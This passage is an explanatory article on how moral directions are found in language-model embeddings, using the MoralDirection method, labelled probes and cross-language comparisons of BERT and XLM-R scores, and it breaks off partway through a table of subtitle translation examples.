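# What moral directions in language models track: the evidence from differences between cultures and eras

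## What is a moral direction in a language model?

A moral direction is a line through the space in which a language model represents text as lists of numbers. Phrases for approved actions ("help a friend") lie towards one end and phrases for disapproved actions ("kill people") towards the other. A language model is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text, usually to predict missing or following words. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt reported a moral direction in the language model BERT in 2019, and in 2021 they presented a fuller version of their method, called MoralDirection. Other groups have since looked for similar moral structure in much larger models.

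Researchers disagree about what a phrase's position on the line measures. It could be the pleasantness of the words, the conventions of the society that wrote the training text, norms that nearly all societies share, or what is actually right. Comparing languages, societies and historical periods helps distinguish these possibilities, because conventions vary with place and time, while some of the others should stay the same.

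### From a sentence to a number

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every token's vector according to the tokens around it, so "kill" ends up with one vector in "kill people" and another in "kill time". The vector that represents a word or sentence is called its embedding. Researchers also call the vectors inside the layers "activations".

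Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, a thousand numbers fix a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where distances and angles work the same way. Training places texts with related meanings near each other in this space and unrelated texts far apart. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) used this property in *BERT has a Moral Compass* to build their first attempt at a moral direction.

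Scoring a whole phrase requires a single vector for it, but a model like BERT produces one vector per token. The Darmstadt group therefore used Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training that makes its sentence vectors comparable in meaning. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) reports that moral scores from an English Sentence-BERT model had a correlation of 0.79 with human answers, while scores from averaging the token vectors of an ordinary English model had a correlation of −0.13. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.)

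A direction in the space is an arrow of length 1. Projecting a vector **u** on a direction **m** measures how far **u** extends along that arrow. We calculate the projection by multiplying each number in **u** by the matching number in **m** and adding up the products.

**u** · **m** = u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + u₃m₃ + …

The idea that a single direction might have a recognisable meaning came from work on gender bias. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took pairs of words that differ in gender, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among the differences. People had to supply these pairs, and such pairs are hard to define for actions, so the Darmstadt group looked for a method that didn't need them.

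### The MoralDirection method, step by step

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, began with a list of verbs. The main text gives the number as 54, but the supplement lists 64. Some are clearly good ("congratulate", "comfort"), some clearly bad ("murder", "slander"), and a few neutral ("travel", "talk"). The good and bad verbs came from the group's earlier Moral Choice Machine, for which researchers had picked verbs by their association with lists of generally positive and negative words. These verbs were therefore chosen partly by a measure of pleasantness, before any moral direction was computed.

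Each verb then goes into ten question templates. For "lie", the questions include "Should I lie?", "Is it allowed to lie?", "Is it polite to lie?" and "Is it good behaviour to lie?". The model turns each question into a sentence vector, and the average of the ten vectors represents the verb. The wording around the verb stays the same, so only the verbs differ between the averages. Hämmerl and colleagues argue that the most prominent remaining difference is the value judgement. However, the questions mix permission, advice and manners, and a model probably doesn't keep these apart either, since Liga, Yu and Magnini found in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) that the components behind moral verdicts also serve other norms.

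Next comes principal component analysis, or PCA, a standard way of finding the main axis of a cloud of points. PCA subtracts the average of the points and then looks for the direction along which they spread out most. Among all arrows **w** of length 1, the first principal component is the one that makes the sum of the squared projections as large as possible:

Σ ( **w** · (**x**ᵢ − **x̄**) )²

Here **x**ᵢ is the averaged vector of the i-th verb and **x̄** is the mean over all verbs. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. The calculation uses no human ratings. It also does not determine which end of the axis is positive, so a researcher has to look at the verbs and label the end with "congratulate" as positive.

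MoralDirection uses the first component as the moral direction **m**. The raw score of a new phrase is the projection of its vector **u** on **m**, score(**u**, **m**) = **u** · **m**. The method then divides all raw scores by the largest absolute value among them, so the final scores range from −1 to 1. In the original study, "kill people" had the largest absolute value, so its score is −1.

A toy case in two dimensions, with invented numbers, shows the whole procedure. Suppose averaging over the templates has left four verbs at these points: "help" at (4, 3), "steal" at (−4, −3), "travel" at (−1.5, 2) and "talk" at (1.5, −2). Their mean is (0, 0), so there is nothing to subtract. The direction of greatest spread is **m** = (0.8, 0.6). "Help" projects to 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, "steal" to −5, and the two neutral verbs to 0. The squared distances of the four points from the centre add up to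 62.5, and 50 of that lies along **m**, so the first component explains 80% of the variance. New phrases can now receive scores:

| Phrase | Invented vector | Projection on **m** | Moral score (divided by 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill people | (−7, −4) | −8.0 | −1.00 |
| eat dirt | (−1, −4) | −3.2 | −0.40 |
| waste water | (−4, 0) | −3.2 | −0.40 |
| greet my guests | (5, 2) | 5.2 | 0.65 |

"Eat dirt" and "waste water" lie in quite different places but get the same score, because projection onto **m** discards any difference perpendicular to it. Two actions that are objectionable for unrelated reasons can therefore get the same score.

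### The original evidence

In BERT, the first component explained 25.64% of the variance among the verbs. Schramowski and colleagues call this the majority of the variance, although it is only about a quarter, and they concede that it could look low. Their better argument is that the next two components did not track approval, since their correlations with human answers were 0.03 and −0.01. In an older model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first two components explained 12.11% and 7.86% of the variance, and they found no single clear direction.

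The human answers came from two studies that used the same 117 yes-or-no questions. Some questions used a bare verb, but most added context, as in "kill time" or "love my parents". In the first study, the moral scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students in Darmstadt. For the second, the researchers recruited people through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform and excluded those who failed control questions or gave the same answer to nearly every question. The correlation was 0.79 for the remaining 234 people, who came from ten countries. The journal version, *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases* (2022), was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

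The scores account for about 60% (the square of these correlations) of the variation in the human answers. That is substantial for a method that isn't fitted to human ratings. But a high correlation is easier to reach on a list that runs from "kill people" to "greet my friend", because a method that only tells the extremes apart will do well. The scores match the human answers less closely for individual phrases. In the following selection from the study, 1 means that all participants answered yes, −1 that all answered no, and 0 an even split.

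| Phrase | BERT's moral score | Students | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The score for "killing time" is encouraging, because a method based only on the word "kill" would have put it near the bottom. "Helping old people" scores barely above neutral, which no group of participants would accept. The two groups disagree about meat and guns, so no score could have matched both.

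Schramowski and colleagues also tested the direction on 966 pairs of statements from ETHICS, a benchmark of scenarios with human moral labels. A typical pair contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person. The direction identified the acceptable statement in 84.16% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, without using any of the benchmark's training examples. The researchers noticed that it had trouble with negation. Hämmerl and colleagues add that a direction built from short, unambiguous phrases will probably work best on similar phrases.

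To test how much the result depends on the choice of verbs, the group repeated the analysis with three random sets of 64 verbs from the thousand most common in English. The first component then explained only 14% to 15% of the variance, and its correlations with the student answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A new list of good and bad verbs, with none from the original list, gave almost the same direction as before (a correlation of 0.92). The direction is therefore stable when the list is made up of praiseworthy and blameworthy actions, and unreliable otherwise. The calculation uses no labels, but people's sense of good and bad enters the procedure through the choice of verbs.

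### Probes trained on human labels

The more common approach today uses labels openly. A probe is a simple function that reads a property off a model's activations, and researchers fit it to examples that people have already sorted. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, did this with the labels of ETHICS in six models. Their probes have the usual form

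P(y = 1 | **h**) = σ( **w** · **h** + b )

where **h** is the activation vector for a scenario, y = 1 is one of the two labels (for instance "acceptable"), b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting **w** and b until the predicted probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. The weight vector **w** then points from one class towards the other. Scaled to length 1 it is a direction like any other, as Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, explains, and new phrases can be projected on it.

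An even simpler method subtracts the average activation of one group of examples from that of another and uses the difference as the direction. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used this method to get directions from 14 models, and scored Reddit posts by projecting their activations onto the directions. Their groups were different kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty. If the two groups are approved and disapproved actions, the same subtraction gives a moral direction.

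PCA finds the direction of greatest spread without using labels, so any agreement with human opinion is a finding. A probe is fitted to reproduce its labels, so its agreement with them is expected, and only its performance on new material is informative. This caution is necessary in a space with thousands of dimensions, because some surface nearly always separates a small set of examples by label. Reblitz-Richardson fitted each of his probes, with 2,049 adjustable numbers, to 64 examples. He refitted every probe on 200 resampled versions of the data to check whether its direction stayed about the same.

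Near-perfect scores are now easy to obtain. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to separate permissible from prohibited cases, and the probes classified every item in the benchmark's test set correctly. Such scores can be misleading. A second set of probes in the same study separated questions about rules from questions about consequences perfectly, but so did simple word counts, and the probe's accuracy dropped to 59% on 32 newly written items. Xu and colleagues likewise concluded that their probes depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates, and found that a probe fitted to everyday moral judgements did little better than chance on scenarios about justice. A direction fitted to one set of labels therefore depends on those labels and on who supplied them.

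### Two senses of "moral"

Both methods produce a number that we might naturally call moral, but the word has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* defines morality in the descriptive sense as a code of conduct that a society, group or individual actually endorses, and in the normative sense as the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* similarly distinguishes what people judge to be good or bad from what is actually good or bad.

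The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares morality to food. What people regard as food includes some indigestible things and leaves out much that would nourish them, so knowing what they regard as food doesn't settle what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. Similarly, an anthropologist can report that a society condemns a form of dress without believing that anyone ought to avoid it. An earlier version of the entry concludes that outsiders can accept a descriptive account of a group's morality without committing themselves to behaving in any particular way. It also notes that writers who count etiquette as part of morality almost always mean morality in the descriptive sense. This is relevant to MoralDirection because one of its ten templates is a question about whether an action is polite.

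Schramowski and colleagues explicitly adopt the descriptive sense. They take the scores to reflect the norms of the people who produced the training text, a group they describe as unknown. They state that language models do not show what is actually right or wrong and that nobody should use them for moral advice. Because BERT was trained on English books and the English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all, they expect it to reflect mainly the norms of 21st-century English-speaking cultures.

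The two user studies could not test that guess. The crowd included 53 people from Brazil, 45 from India, and 111 from Britain, the United States and Canada. The scores fitted the crowd's pooled answers about as well as they fitted those of the students in Darmstadt. A direction that followed norms common to nearly everyone would give this result, but so would one that followed English-speaking convention, if all these people agree on most of the 117 questions. The group named other languages and cultures as a subject for later work.

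## What could the direction be tracking, and what would each answer predict?

The possible answers mostly agree about killing, stealing and greeting guests, so the two user studies could not tell them apart. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes the general problem for probes. When two candidate labels agree on every example in the fitting data, those data cannot show which one the probe tracks, so researchers need examples on which the labels differ. Writing down what each candidate would predict helps researchers find such examples.

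### The candidates

The direction may track only valence, the psychologists' term for how pleasant or unpleasant a word or event is. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one short story for each of nine emotion categories, averaged a model's activations over 50 paraphrases of each story, and took the first principal component of the nine averages. The MoralDirection method is similar but uses verbs instead of emotions. The resulting valence direction separated positive film reviews from negative ones about as well as a classifier fitted to 5,000 labelled examples, and most of the 14 models they tried had a similar direction. A PCA on the Darmstadt group's verbs could easily produce the same axis, because the verbs were chosen partly by how pleasant they were.

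Some errors also suggest that the direction tracks positive or negative sentiment. Hämmerl and colleagues found that English models gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score while German models gave its translation a negative one, and they suspect that the words "like you" raised the English score. Work on newer models is also consistent with this reading. Reblitz-Richardson found that his probes for six kinds of moral concern share a much larger component than his probes for matched non-moral concepts do, but he did not run the control that would show whether this component is moral or emotional. In the models that Liga and colleagues studied, the components behind moral verdicts also respond when something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question.

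A broader version of this candidate is that the direction tracks goodness of every kind, so that a good deed, a good sentence and an expensive watch all lie towards the same end. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this with sentences whose moral content varied independently of their grammar, or of the price of an object they mentioned. Many models mixed these up. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence is grammatically correct. But the effect was mostly one-way. At the layer where the mixing was greatest, moral content shifted a sentence's position on the grammar direction, while grammatical errors had no detectable effect on its position on the moral direction. A direction that tracked general goodness should have responded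 to both, so this is some evidence against the broader version.

Schramowski and colleagues favour the view that the direction tracks local convention. Models learn to predict what people write, and people often write about what those around them approve of and punish. In its strongest form, this view allows for several conventions in one model, so a phrase in Arabic, or one that mentions Lagos, would get the score that fits its setting.

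Alternatively, the direction may track one dominant convention, recent English-language opinion. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) reports that only about 7% of the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020, was in a language other than English. Hämmerl and colleagues asked whether multilingual models learn moral norms from English and apply them to other languages. If so, the direction would score a Czech phrase, or one that mentions ancient Rome, as present-day Americans and Britons would judge it.

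The direction might instead track norms that most societies share. Societies disagree about marriage, dress and diet, but nearly all condemn murder within the group. The disagreements in the training text might largely cancel out, leaving the shared norms as the main axis. The original study's materials favour this outcome because, as Ramezani and Xu observe, people around the world agree on most of the norms in its user study.

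Moral correctness is the most ambitious candidate, and the best argument for it is an analogy with factual truth. Models learn from people who hold many false beliefs, yet probes can separate true statements from false ones fairly well. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a large model to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and it stayed in character in 98% of identity checks. But its representation of false claims that the figures would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", changed little. The training moved these claims only 5% of the way from the probe's average for false statements to its average for true ones.

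Something similar might hold for morality. Suppose there are moral truths, and people's mistakes about them come from ignorance and self-interest, which differ from place to place. A model trained on enough testimony might then come to represent the truths that best explain where people converge. Anyone who thinks right and wrong depend only on what people approve of will reject this candidate, for reasons that no experiment on a language model could test.

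### What a researcher can change

A researcher can hold the model fixed and vary the language of the phrase, or the society or period that the prompt names. Ramezani and Xu varied the country, scoring phrases of the form "getting a divorce in [Country]" and comparing the scores with surveys from dozens of countries. A researcher can also vary the training text, but this takes more work because it requires a different model, such as one trained only on Chinese or only on text from before 1900.

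The remaining choice is whether to use consensus items or contested ones. In the World Values Survey, which Ramezani and Xu used for 55 countries, national averages are close on violence against other people (a consensus item) and far apart on divorce (a contested one). This choice largely determines whether the other changes can distinguish the candidate explanations. Translating "kill people" into five languages tests very little, because every candidate predicts the same result. Hämmerl and colleagues acknowledge that the statements they took from the Darmstadt study were not designed to bring out cultural differences.

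The table gives the prediction for each candidate as if the direction tracked only that one, but a real direction may track several. A prediction of "no change" also has to allow for noise, because a bad translation or odd wording can move a score.

| If the direction tracks… | Translate the phrase | Name another society or period | Change the training text | Compare consensus and contested items |
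|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pleasantness | Little change | The same shift for every practice, if the name itself sounds pleasant or unpleasant | Little change, even with old text | No systematic difference; the wording decides |
| Local convention | Contested items move towards the speakers' view | Contested items move towards that society's view | Contested items move towards the new authors' view | Consensus items stay put, contested items move |
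| Dominant convention | No change | No change | Contested items move if the new text has a different majority view | Clear scores on both, in line with recent English-language opinion |
| Shared norms | No change | No change | No change | Clear scores on consensus items, near zero on contested ones |
| Moral correctness | No change | Change only where the circumstances alter the case | No change, if the text is informative enough | Clear scores on both, possibly against present opinion |

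The row for word pleasantness reflects how stable these associations are across languages and decades. *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney-Wails and Caliskan, 2020) measured a word's pleasantness by how much closer its vector lies to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones. In seven languages, the scores' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.73 (Turkish) to 0.87 (English). Scores from English text of each decade between 1800 and 1990 correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with ratings from the 1980s. The method also detected variation where it existed, since the association of science with men rather than women varied more than three times as much across the languages as the preference for flowers over insects.

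Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, also collected ratings of 100,000 words in ten languages and found that the emotional content of words stays consistent when they are translated. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) reports that the positive–negative axis is largely the same in English, Polish and French. Morally loaded words may be less stable than most. Among 143 words that people had rated in all seven of Toney-Wails and Caliskan's languages, "execution" varied most and "torture" was in the top five, though even these differences were small. If the direction measures only the tone of words, we should therefore expect moral scores to stay the same across languages and centuries.

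### Three practices

Killing a stranger for fun is a consensus item, at least if the stranger belongs to the community, since many societies have been more tolerant of killing outsiders. All five candidates predict a score near −1 in every language, for every named society and after every kind of training, so measuring this item in more languages would not help show which candidate is right.

Adding a pleasant word to the description of a bad act would be a better test. One such word is "fun", and BERT's moral score for "having fun" is 0.3. If the direction only added up the pleasantness of words, "kill a stranger for fun" should score higher than "kill a stranger". If it tracked any of the other four candidates, the longer phrase should score the same or lower, because killing for fun rules out self-defence and every other excuse.

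Divorce separates the candidates better:

- Word pleasantness predicts a somewhat negative score everywhere, because divorce goes with quarrels and loss in any language.
- Local convention predicts scores that follow national opinion.
- A dominant convention predicts mild acceptance, whichever country the prompt names.
- Shared norms predict a score near zero.
- Moral correctness predicts one answer for like circumstances, though people disagree about what it is. It might differ between a country where a divorced woman keeps her property and one where she loses it.

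Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 rated divorce in rich Western countries as less acceptable than survey respondents there did. They measured GPT-3's verdicts using the probabilities of words such as "right" and "wrong", not a moral direction. The unpleasantness of the word "divorce" could explain the low rating, but so could a large share of older or religious text in the training data, so the result does little to distinguish between these explanations.

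Slavery is the most instructive case because today's societies agree in condemning it and many past societies accepted it. If the direction tracks local convention, slavery should score more favourably when the prompt names ancient Rome or when the training text comes from slaveholders. If it tracks a dominant convention, a present-day model should score slavery as wrong whatever society the prompt names, but a model trained only on text from a slaveholding period should score it as acceptable. If it tracks norms shared by "nearly all known societies", the score should be near zero if that phrase includes past societies and clearly negative if it covers only living ones.

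If the direction tracks moral correctness, and slavery was always wrong, then it should score slavery as wrong in models trained on text from any era. It should do the same if it tracks word pleasantness, because "slave" was already an insult when slavery was legal. So if a historical model scored slavery as wrong, that would be evidence for correctness only after researchers had ruled out the word's tone and the influence of abolitionist writing in the training text.

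### Which candidates the table can separate

Local convention is the easiest candidate to test, because it is the only one that predicts that scores for contested items will change with the language of the phrase and the society named in the prompt. To support this candidate, the changes must also match what people in that society think. Ramezani and Xu point out that English text about another country may give an outsider's view of it. If a score changes when the prompt names Nigeria, the change could reflect what Americans write about Nigerians, in which case the direction would still be tracking the dominant convention.

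Contested items also help distinguish tracking a dominant convention from tracking norms that all societies share. If a present-day model gives clear verdicts on divorce or casual sex that match recent English-language opinion, it is tracking more than those shared norms.

Varying place and time does little to separate the pleasantness of an item's words from its moral status. To do that, researchers need items in which the two differ, such as noble acts in grim surroundings. One good deed that Cho and colleagues used to build their moral direction is smuggling clean water into a war-torn city at the risk of being shot. Almost every word in that description is unpleasant or neutral, so a direction that tracks pleasantness should score it low.

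If nothing moved at all between languages or named societies, this would count against local convention and leave the other four candidates standing.

### Today's consensus and what is right

For a model trained on today's text, nothing in the table separates moral correctness from present consensus. A model that condemns slavery, for example, fits both explanations. Perfect translations and unlimited data would not change this.

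To see why, let c(a) be today's consensus verdict on an action a, and let r(a) be the correct verdict. An experiment can favour one candidate over the other only on the set of actions where the two differ:

D = { a : c(a) ≠ r(a) }

To put any action in D, researchers must know r(a) independently of c(a). But they either label actions using their own moral judgement, which is a product of the present, or collect labels from people living now. Both methods substitute c(a) for r(a), so D is empty by construction.

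Slavery can help distinguish a direction that tracks moral correctness from one that tracks the conventions of 1800, because those conventions accepted slavery and were wrong. But it can't distinguish correctness from today's conventions, which also condemn slavery. The same limit applies to any practice we list as a past moral error, because we judge what counts as an error by our present views.

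Suppose a test has 100 items labeled according to today's consensus, which is mistaken about five of them, though nobody knows which. A direction that tracks consensus perfectly would score 100, while one that tracks correctness perfectly would score 95, because the researchers would count its correct answers on those five items as errors.

Factual beliefs are easier to handle than moral ones because researchers can check them against independent evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues could separate what people of Darwin's time believed about the aether from what is true, because physicists have evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Even for facts, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) cautions that truth probes probably capture an overlap of widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. A researcher who suspects this can test the probe on popular misconceptions, but there is no agreed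 list of popular moral misconceptions for testing a moral probe the same way.

Methods that don't use human labels still have this problem, because researchers evaluate the results against human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that labels moral judgements without supervision, and concludes that models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. Its evidence is the algorithm's performance on benchmarks such as ETHICS, whose answers come from people. Critics raised the same problem with Delphi, a model trained on human moral judgements. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports their objection that an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority or the status quo and is "not inherently correct".

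Only items on which the present consensus may be mistaken could separate the two candidates. Eating meat is a plausible example. BERT's direction puts "eating meat" almost as low as "eating humans" (−0.7), whereas the crowd mostly approved of it. A committed vegetarian could conclude that the direction is right and the crowd wrong. But when Schramowski and colleagues had BERT fill the gap in "Eating meat is a … behaviour", its top three words were "dangerous", "healthy" and "prohibited", which suggests that the low score may simply reflect text about food safety and religious bans. We would have to agree on whether eating meat is wrong before we could count the score as evidence for or against the direction tracking moral correctness.

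## Do moral scores change from one language to another?

Moral scores for the short phrases in the Darmstadt study change little between languages. Hämmerl and colleagues ran MoralDirection in five languages and found that the phrases ranked in roughly the same order in each. The largest score differences they examined came mostly from misread words. When they applied the method to a moral questionnaire, the scores did not differ between languages the way people's answers differ between countries.

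The study, posted in 2022 and published in 2023, covers models with about 110 to 125 million parameters each. Even small open models now have several billion.

### Five languages and six models

The languages were Modern Standard Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese. All five have plenty of training text, and machine translation works well for them. The multilingual model was XLM-R, trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text in about a hundred languages. The group also picked a monolingual model of similar size for each language.

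This set-up can be used to look for English influence. If XLM-R learns its norms from English and applies them to Arabic, its Arabic and English scores should agree more closely than those of an Arabic-only model and an English-only model.

The group machine-translated the test questions, along with the verbs and question templates that define the direction, and corrected some of the wording. It then compared the scores in each language with the answers of the 234 crowd participants from the original study. These participants are a poor standard for this comparison because Schramowski and colleagues had recruited only four people in Germany and none in China, the Czech Republic or any Arabic-speaking country. A Chinese model that accurately tracked Chinese opinion would therefore appear less accurate wherever that opinion differed from the crowd's.

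### Why averaged token vectors failed

The group first used the simplest sentence vector, the average of a sentence's token vectors. For XLM-R, the resulting moral scores correlated with the human answers at between −0.30 (English) and 0.10 (Chinese). The monolingual models did well in Chinese (0.70), moderately well in Arabic (0.46) and badly in the other three languages. An older multilingual model, mBERT, reached 0.65 in English and 0.62 in Chinese but did no better than chance in the rest.

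These models learn by guessing hidden words, which doesn't require sentences with similar meanings to have similar averages. The averages also carry information about grammar and topic, so the axis of greatest spread that PCA finds among the verbs may be unrelated to approval. This plausibly explains the failures, but not why Chinese was an exception. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that details of the training or the amount of data may explain it.

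A multilingual Sentence-BERT version of XLM-R already existed, and its scores fitted the human answers well. It was trained on parallel data (sentences paired with their translations) to imitate the vectors of an English "teacher" model. This training pushes the vectors of a sentence and its translation closer together, so if the Arabic and English scores agree, the reason may be the extra training and not what XLM-R had learned from Arabic text.

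The group therefore trained its own versions on MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 English sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The training moves a sentence's vector towards the vector of a sentence that follows from it and away from the vectors of other sentences. The group trained each monolingual model on the collection in that model's language, and XLM-R on all five language versions. The training never paired a sentence with its translation.

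| Correlation with the crowd's answers | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, retrained by the group | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Monolingual models, retrained by the group | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| XLM-R, existing version trained on parallel data | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

MoralDirection works about as well in the other four languages as in English. The lowest figure is for Czech in XLM-R, which was trained on only 4.4 gigabytes of Czech text, compared with 80 for the Czech model. Since the Czech model matches the crowd's answers better, the group suspects a flaw in how XLM-R represents Czech. Arabic is less clear, because both models match the crowd's answers less well in that language. This could reflect a real difference in attitudes, but the group had no answers from Arabic speakers to test that against.

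The retraining used MultiNLI, an English collection, and four translations of it, so even the "monolingual" models finished their training on translated English sentences. The group acknowledges that its data are implicitly parallel. This might have made the models more alike than training on texts originally written in each language would have.

### How closely the languages agree

Each figure in the next table is the correlation between the test questions' moral scores in two languages.

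| Pair | Two monolingual models | XLM-R, retrained by the group | XLM-R, trained on parallel data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Chinese–English | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Czech–English | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Arabic–English | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| German–Chinese | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| German–Czech | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| German–Arabic | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Chinese–Czech | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
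| Chinese–Arabic | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Czech–Arabic | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Putting the languages into one model did not generally make their moral scores more alike. Averaged over all ten pairs of languages, the correlation is about 0.90 for the monolingual models and slightly lower for XLM-R. German and Chinese scores are closer to English ones in XLM-R than in the monolingual models, while Arabic scores are no closer and Czech scores are slightly further away. Hämmerl and colleagues think the German and Chinese results may show some interference from English. But German and Chinese also moved closer to each other, which could simply mean that XLM-R represents its better-resourced languages in similar ways.

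As a baseline, the study also compares two models that read the same language. The English model's scores correlate with XLM-R's English scores at 0.93. The correlations are 0.95 for German, 0.94 for Chinese, 0.86 for Czech and 0.84 for Arabic, which again average about 0.90. Switching models within a language therefore changes the scores about as much as switching both the model and the language, so the language itself seems to matter very little on these questions.

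Scores in different languages also resemble each other more than they resemble human opinion. In XLM-R, the German scores correlate with the crowd's answers at 0.81 and the English scores at 0.86. If the two sets of scores had only this fit to the crowd in common, we would expect them to correlate at about 0.70 (0.81 × 0.86). They correlate at 0.95, so they must depart from the crowd's answers on many of the same phrases. The same is true of the separate German and English models, whose scores correlate at 0.89 where we would expect 0.72. Some of this extra agreement may come from the yes-or-no format, which pushes human answers to the extremes. Other possible causes are the shared retraining material and the emotional tone of the words, which changes little in translation.

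In the version trained on parallel data, moral scores correlate at 0.96 to 0.98 between languages, which is higher than the correlation between any version's scores and the crowd's judgments. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that this training makes other languages artificially similar to English and more or less removes cultural differences.

Small changes in these correlations are weak evidence. *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), an early report on the same parallel-data model, gave correlations with English of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 in the later study. This difference may be due to edits to the translated questions, and it is nearly as large as the rise from 0.89 to 0.95 that might indicate English influence on German.

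### How a high correlation can hide disagreement

Moral scores in two languages can have a correlation of 0.9 even when the scores for contested items are completely opposed, if most items on the list are consensus ones. In an invented list of 50 items, 40 are consensus items, such as murder and helping a neighbour. Half of these score +1 and half −1, and each has the same score in both languages. The other ten are contested, such as divorce. In language A, five of them score +0.5 and five −0.5, and in language B all ten have the opposite sign. The correlation across all 50 items is still about 0.9.

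The average score is zero in both languages, so the formula for the correlation reduces to

r = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √( Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ² )

where xᵢ is the score of item i in language A and yᵢ its score in language B.

| Items | Number | Product xᵢyᵢ for each | Sum of products | Sum of squares in each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Contested | 10 | −0.25 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 50 | | 37.5 | 42.5 |

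The correlation across all items is 37.5 / 42.5, or 0.88. Among the ten contested items alone it is −1, the strongest possible disagreement between the scores in the two languages. The overall correlation is still high because there are more consensus items, and each one counts four times as much in the sums because its score is further from zero.

The Darmstadt study used 117 items. The same kind of reversal on 11 of them would still leave a correlation of 0.95, which is the figure for German and English in XLM-R. The correlation therefore can't rule out that the German and English scores are reversed on 11 items, though nothing suggests that they are.

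A lower correlation is ambiguous too, because random error can produce one without any moral disagreement. Suppose the scores in two languages both equal the same underlying judgement plus separate errors. If the judgements have variance V and the errors in each language have variance E, then

r = V / (V + E)

If E is 28% of V, this gives 0.78, the figure for Czech and Arabic in XLM-R. Error is the more likely explanation here, because XLM-R was trained on little text in either language and the scores from separate Czech and Arabic models agree much better (0.89).

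### Film subtitles and misread words

To find out what explains the differences, the group studied film subtitles, which are short, often concern how people treat each other, and exist in parallel versions. The researchers scored English–German and English–Czech pairs. Many of the largest gaps in score at first came from subtitles that were mistranslated or matched with the wrong line, so they filtered out pairs that a translation model rated implausible. For each combination of models, they then read the 500 remaining pairs with the largest gaps.

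Most of those gaps appeared to be errors by the models. The table shows some of the group's examples, with the original's score first and its English equivalent's second.

| Original | English | Monolingual models | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pures Gift. (German) | Pure poison. | −0.61 / −0.71 | 0.65 / −0.69 |
| Ich erwürg dich! (German) | I'll strangle you! | −0.41 / −0.58 | 0.90 / −0.62 |
| Verräter wie Sie! (German) | Traitors like you! | −0.56 / 0.19 | −0.39 / 0.72 |
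| Jste vrah! (Czech) | You're a murderer! | −0.97 / −0.99 | 0.38 / −0.77 |
| Otrávils nás. (Czech) | You poisoned us. | 0.37 / −0.82 | −0.62 / −0.63 |
| To je opravdu štědré. (Czech) | It's very generous. | 0.50 / 0.88 | −0.46 / 1.00 |

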